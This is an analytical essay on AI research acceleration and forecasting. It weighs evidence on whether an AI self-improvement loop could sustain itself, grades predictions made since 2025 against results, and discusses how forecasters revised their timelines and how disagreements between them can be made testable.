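This example assumes that twice as many AIs write twice as many useful papers. Naam argues that adding agents to a hard problem brings much smaller gains. In the best evidence he found on large teams, each doubling in size adds a constant amount, or sometimes less, to the difficulty of the problems a team can solve. The last column of the table shows the example with similar returns, where each doubling in the number of AIs adds only one paper a month.

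| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed | Months, if output doubles with the number of AIs | Months, if each doubling in AIs adds one paper a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The two columns start out the same, so an observer who saw only the first two doublings could not tell which assumption was right.

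Naam also cites OpenAI's own figures, which show 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. This probably overstates the problem, because OpenAI's staff also use tokens for other work, a shortage of chips may limit the number of experiments, and researchers could learn more from better-chosen experiments without running more of them.

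Cunningham and colleagues report a more direct test, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress, measured in a single run, levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

Large teams of agents have also had successes. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel for 88 hours, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much each one contributed. He accepts that more agents can finish many separate tasks faster, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. His evidence therefore weakens the assumption of proportional returns, but it is less useful for predicting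 how more agents would affect research as a whole. It also comes from current models, whereas the feedback loop would make each AI researcher better as well as increase their number.

### Measuring the strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback in the present, when people still do much of the research. They use Epoch AI's capability index and multiply three quantities:

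return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. The return to research corresponds to r, and they set it at 1 because software efficiency and research input had both been growing about threefold a year. For the last term they use 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. For the product to reach 1, an extra index point must therefore make research about 15% more productive.

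The economists estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. The economists think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

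Naam is more pessimistic and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The same formula gives a similar answer with more cautious inputs. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that gain came over the same 16 points, the product would be between 0.14 and 0.28, about four to seven times too small for the loop to sustain itself.

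Both calculations average over a long period, and the feedback may have strengthened recently. If the first 8 of the 16 points had no effect on research and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

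The return to research is uncertain too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return unless efficiency is also improving faster.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published many figures about their own use of AI, most of which measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. By the company's count, Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, and engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since some of it may be unnecessary or easy to write.

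OpenAI's spending figures have the same limitation. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers found the tools worth using, but not how much faster they made discoveries.

Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. The model's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This skill is closer to what the feedback loop depends on, because choosing good experiments saves computing power. But Anthropic was judging its own product. According to Naam, Anthropic's records show that AI took part in more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them on its own.

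The most independent evidence so far is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. The study attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the most useful evidence from the public version. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and said in its filing for the sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

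*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the critics' objection that Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on compute could explain its progress. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need compute to run experiments and agents.

Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that r is above 1, because adding many AI researchers can double the pace of progress once before growing difficulty slows it again. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace that kept rising while the number of chips and people stayed the same, or at least rose faster than growth in chips and people could explain.

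### How one forecasting model combines these forces

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combined both expectations in one simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's time-horizon trend and flattens it to account for slower growth in compute and staff. It also steepens the trend to account for AI's contribution to research and the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Users can turn off this last assumption or choose a trend that slows.

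The simulation has three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a project's entire coding staff, and its length depends heavily on the time horizon such a system would need. The second ends when AI matches the best human at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates or fizzles out.

Once AI can do the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the project runs short of compute for experiments. Acceleration then depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The model has a separate parameter for each of these two effects, whereas r combines them.

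The model's authors say that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Changes to the model, mostly in how it treats AI's contribution to research, moved its date for automated coding by several years. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

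### Spreading probability over r

A forecaster who accepts Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 for r could spread her probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 50% chance that r is above 1. If she decides that scale-dependent methods lower every value by 20%, the chance falls to 34%. Davidson has been somewhat more confident. A comment on *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes his earlier estimate of about a 65% chance that r is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which he wrote with Tom Houlden, gives about a 60% chance of an explosion that compresses more than three years of progress into less than one.

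The next table uses the simple formula, with AI doing all the research and the first doubling taking six months.

| r | Efficiency gain after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.5-fold | 18-fold | 54-fold |
| 0.9 | 3.8-fold | 36-fold | 220-fold |
| 1.0 | 4.0-fold | 64-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 1.1 | 4.2-fold | 170-fold | 65,000-fold |
| 1.3 | 4.8-fold | Past the formula's limit | Past the formula's limit |

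Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the first year's gain by only about 10%, but after five years the results differ almost 300-fold, because each gain changes the speed of the next. The forecaster should therefore mix the results for different values of r rather than average the values first. If she gives 0.9 and 1.1 equal weight, their average of 1.0 gives a five-year forecast of 1,024-fold, which neither value predicts.

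One year of results would hardly change these weights. Published estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from 3-fold to 10-fold, so nobody could reliably tell a 3.8-fold gain from a 4.2-fold one. If the measurement had a typical error of 30%, a measured gain of 4.2-fold would favour r = 1.1 over r = 0.9 by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

Next year's forecast depends even less on r while people still do part of the research. But the timescale shrinks if automation makes the first doubling much faster. Eth and Davidson suggested that the first doubling might take only a month or two. If it took one month, the gains in the five-year column would arrive in ten months.

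The forecaster also has to allow for full automation coming late or never. If she gives full automation a 40% chance by some date, and a 50% chance that r is then above 1, self-sustaining acceleration by that date has at most a 20% chance. She should keep the two probabilities separate, since evidence that AI can do more research tasks raises the first without necessarily affecting the second.

Better evidence about r would have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get it. A company could randomly assign more staff to some research teams and more computing power to others, then compare their progress. As an easier substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute,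 or both.

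## What forecasters have predicted since 2025 and how they changed their minds

Until companies run and publish such experiments, forecasters have to rely on public results. Many predictions about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. Most forecasts of test scores and company revenue were too low, but several company leaders expected AI to surpass people sooner than it did.

### Predictions and results

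Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more varied monthly panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) and members of the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025 and later graded his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions, including several from company leaders.

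| Question | Forecaster and date | Median (range, if given) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
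| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Institute's experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | Not yet due |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $38 billion in the scenario | About $65 billion |
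| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No probability given | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, xAI | No probability given | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, only the 33% score is comparable with the experts' 14%. It comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and is GPT-5.2's result on the Hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 without naming the problem set. That figure may be for an easier set, because the best models scored 53% on medium problems and 0% on hard ones when the benchmark launched in June 2025, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*.

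That Hard set had 15 problems, so 14% meant solving about two and 33% meant solving five. A commenter on the institute's post added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The best single score therefore rose from one problem to five, while the number solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, since they had not expected a median score of 33% until the end of 2030.

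The time-horizon forecasts show which trend people were using. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would mean doubling about every seven months, METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was open.

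Superforecasters' predictions had also been too low in an earlier tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to the scores language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Multiplying each group's probabilities together favours the experts by about 17 to 1, but the evidence is weaker than that because the same improvement in language models probably produced all three scores.

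AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, though the result still lacks formal validation. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

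### A forecast halfway between two trends

In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace it had kept since 2024 or slow to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. He attributes many of his misses to this, because progress stayed on the faster trend.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If 6 points a year is the slower trend, the best score would rise 8 points on that trend and 18.7 on the faster one over the 16 months from the end of August 2025 to the end of 2026, with a midpoint of 13.3.

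If both trends are equally likely to continue, a forecast halfway between them will be off by 5.3 points either way. A forecast that follows one trend will be off by either zero or 10.7 points. The average error is the same, but the halfway forecast has half the expected squared error, a measure that gives large misses more weight. A forecaster who thinks both trends are equally likely and has to give one number can therefore reasonably choose the middle.

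The range around that number matters more. Suppose results vary around each trend with a standard deviation of 3 points:

| Forecast | Middle | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve around the halfway point | 13.3 points | 9.5 to 17.2 |
| Equal mixture of the two trends | 13.3 points | 5.5 to 21.2 |

The faster trend's 18.7 points fall outside the single curve's range but well inside the mixture's. Todd's record shows some signs of this problem. Three of his five panel forecasts fell within his stated range or still could, and the other two were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to judge his ranges, especially since the same mistaken view of the trend could have caused both misses.

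Todd's FrontierMath forecast is harder to defend as a compromise. One model had already reached 27% in April 2025, yet Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey had expected 40% by the end of 2025. If the two questions used similar scoring rules, Todd's forecast was low even for someone who expected slower progress.

The scale was part of the problem. Todd writes that he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Log odds, which Erdil and Sevilla used for benchmark scores, account for this near both 0% and 100%. The score rose from 27% in mid-April 2025 to about 40% at the end of the year. An equal rise in log odds over the next eight and a half months would have brought it to about 55% in mid-September 2026, well above Todd's 32% but far below the actual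 94%.

A mixture of the old trend and the new one would therefore have been more accurate than Todd's forecast but still too low. To give a score of 94% a realistic probability, the mixture also needed a model in which progress accelerated again. If that model had a weight of 20% and gave a 30% chance of a score above 90%, it would have contributed 6 percentage points to the probability of such a score. Todd says he gave further acceleration too little weight.

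The 2025 and September 2026 scores may not be fully comparable, because they probably come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so fixing the keys could explain some of the jump. It is unlikely to explain most of the jump, given how much mathematics AI systems have done outside the benchmark.

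### Predictions that came late

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI research is rapidly automated in 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's grading, which Todd cites, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. After 18 months, they are about two to five months behind it. At the same ratio, an event the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen between July 2027 and February 2028.

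Revenue has far exceeded the scenario's forecast, but its superexponential line for time horizons rose too fast. In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, still short of the four hours the line gave for the end of 2025. Mythos Preview is sometimes quoted at four hours, which is higher than METR's figure. Todd also notes that the scenario represented the most likely course of events, which the AI Futures Project placed earlier than its median. A forecaster who thinks long delays are possible can expect the most likely date to pass without the event, so a forecast can still be good when that happens.

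The scenario's boldest predictions aren't due yet. One is the arrival of a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI system with which a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as an engineer. Accurate forecasts of revenue and test scores in 2026 are only weak evidence about when such a system will exist.

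Company leaders often predicted even narrower developments too early. In May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with 80% of code, below the 90% that Amodei had predicted for 2025. Sam Altman also predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed. Todd says someone who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The ledger counts only one success among five settled predictions, an AI system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But it selects the loudest claims, so it can't show how often leaders' predictions come true in general.

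Some of AI company leaders' biggest predictions stay the same number of years away as time passes. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Musk as saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Amodei had described something like AGI as two to three years away and gave the same estimate 20 months later. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes a March 2025 policy document in which Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was sceptical, but that period has not ended.

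At least one benchmark forecast was too high rather than too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and the result was 80.9%. They were expecting one model to solve slightly more of the problems than all the models Epoch AI had tested had solved between them, which was 87%. Some respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing.

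Effects on the wider economy stayed small, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. This supports caution about how quickly AI changes employment and national output, but it isn't evidence against the benchmark trends, which measure something else. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, a little more than the 4% most of the panel had predicted. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public alarm, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

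### How forecasters revised their dates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lengthened his timeline when progress in 2025 was merely fast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports his probabilities that AI will be able to do all AI research and development:

| Date | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
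| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

He had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might bring METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 fell short of that. He put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days and expected about 170 days over the next two years. For full automation by 2029, he thought models would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave it about a 25% chance.

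Later progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. The series that ends with GPT-6 Astra has a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is closer to 96 days than to 170. This figure is second-hand and is for the 50% horizon, so it can't simply replace his 80% estimate. But it undercuts his main reason for the August revision, which was the absence of unusually fast progress.

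An earlier model by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, moved the median to 2032, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all the coding, and less because of new evidence about AI.

A correction like this is evidence about the forecaster's model rather than about AI, but it should still affect the forecast because the model probably contains other mistakes. Lifland allows for them by moving the model's dates later. He moved the earlier model's median from December 2028 to 2030. With his settings, the new model's median for an automated coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032 to account for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

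Kokotajlo mostly adopted the model's later dates, although they conflicted with his intuition. He still found it hard to believe that automated coding was more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He had seen researchers overcome one supposed limit after another, but he took seriously AI's difficulty with learning continuously on the job and with learning from as few examples as people need.

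The Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved towards expecting larger effects from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is the technology of a decade, level 8 of a century and level 9 of a millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed little, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one.

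Those experts still gave a median of 2050 for AGI, with an interquartile range of 2039 to 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a combination of forecasts from two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, with a median of 2030. Differences between the questions may explain part of the 20-year gap. The institute's question requires more than half of the panel to agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

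A single result could move short-term forecasts much further. In late 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this already beat the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered the AI Digest survey before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, 22 forecasters predicted 42.4%, close to the actual 40.7%. The large revision was correct because o3 had changed both the starting point of the forecast and the evidence about how fast scores would rise.

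### Whether beliefs moved too much

Forecasters who often change their minds may be learning or reacting to noise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a test that works even before the outcome is known. It compares how much a forecaster's beliefs have moved with how much their uncertainty has fallen.

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule from a sound starting belief, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

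Suppose a forecaster's probability that AI will automate its own research by 2033 goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and up to 70% again:

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 70% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.04 |

She moved three times as much as her gain in certainty would justify. The rule holds because a consistent forecaster can't expect her own probability to rise, or she would raise it immediately. In a revision from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (q − p)(1 − 2p). Since q − p should average zero, this difference should too.

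But a single path is weak evidence of overreaction. A perfect Bayesian whose evidence was equally likely to move her forecast 20 points up or down at each of these steps would follow exactly this path one time in eight. The chance that she would follow it on five unrelated questions is about one in 33,000, so a forecaster who did would have good reason to suspect that she overreacts. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, though, because the same model release can move forecasts on all of them.

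Greenblatt's revision from 25% to 15% produces 0.01 of movement and reduces uncertainty by 0.06. Movement is smaller than the fall in uncertainty for any single revision from 25% towards zero, so this result alone doesn't show that he moved too little. If he then returned to 25%, his total movement would be 0.02 with no fall in uncertainty. To apply the test to Kokotajlo or Lifland, an analyst would need their probabilities for one fixed claim on several dates, not just changes in their median years.

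Whether forecasters change their minds too much or too little may depend on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AI forecasters could easily do both, by making too much of one disappointing release and too little of a full year in which scores beat their forecasts. The movement test could miss both errors if they cancelled out.

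It can also miss slow drift. Someone who says every year that AGI is three years away hardly changes her stated interval, but her probability of AGI by any fixed year keeps falling. She can detect this by checking whether her revisions usually go in the same direction.

### Making a disagreement testable

Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can learn sooner whose model is better by comparing predictions for a date a few months or a year away. They each write down their predictions, find the question on which they differ most relative to the likely noise, and agree in advance how much each possible result should change their views.

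Greenblatt had already quantified his disagreement with Kokotajlo. He expected a doubling time of 170 days, and gave a 10% to 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast on average before models could reliably do month-long tasks. He thought Kokotajlo's probability was about 35%. Both men therefore gave some weight to each growth rate.

Start both from METR's January estimate for GPT-5, 214 minutes in August 2025. After 13 months, doubling every 170 days leads to about 18 hours and doubling every 85 days to about 87. METR's wide interval for Mythos Preview implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 doublings for a single measurement. If a result landed exactly on one of the predictions, it would favour that rate by the following ratios:

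| Time since August 2025 | Gap between the predictions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 doublings | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.1 doublings | 3 |
| 13 months | 2.3 doublings | More than 200 |

A 13-month test could have been nearly decisive, though a three-month test would have been almost useless. GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours in early September 2026 fell almost exactly midway between the predictions on a logarithmic scale, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and neither man should change the weight he gives the faster rate.

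That conclusion depends on the starting value. If METR's March correction lowered GPT-5's estimate by the full 20%, both predictions fall and the same 40 hours favours the faster rate by about 5 to 1. A forecaster who had given the faster rate a 12.5% chance would move to 42%, and one who had given it 35% would move to 73%. Whoever sets up such a test should specify which version of the data to use and what happens if the testers revise it.

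The 40-hour result also fits neither rate well. With the January starting value, each prediction missed by nearly 1.2 doublings, which should happen only about one time in ten if the rate is right. A useful agreement would include at least one more hypothesis, such as a lasting speedup from reasoning models without further acceleration. It would also distinguish the pace from its cause, because Kokotajlo claimed that superexponential growth would shorten the doubling time, and better training methods could also shorten it.

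In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict AI's acceleration and its effects on society under several hypothetical evaluation results. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance of rapid acceleration and another gives 10%. If a particular test result would move them to 65% and 55%, the test is worth running because that result would settle most of their disagreement. If the result would move them only to 62% and 11%, they should look for a different test.
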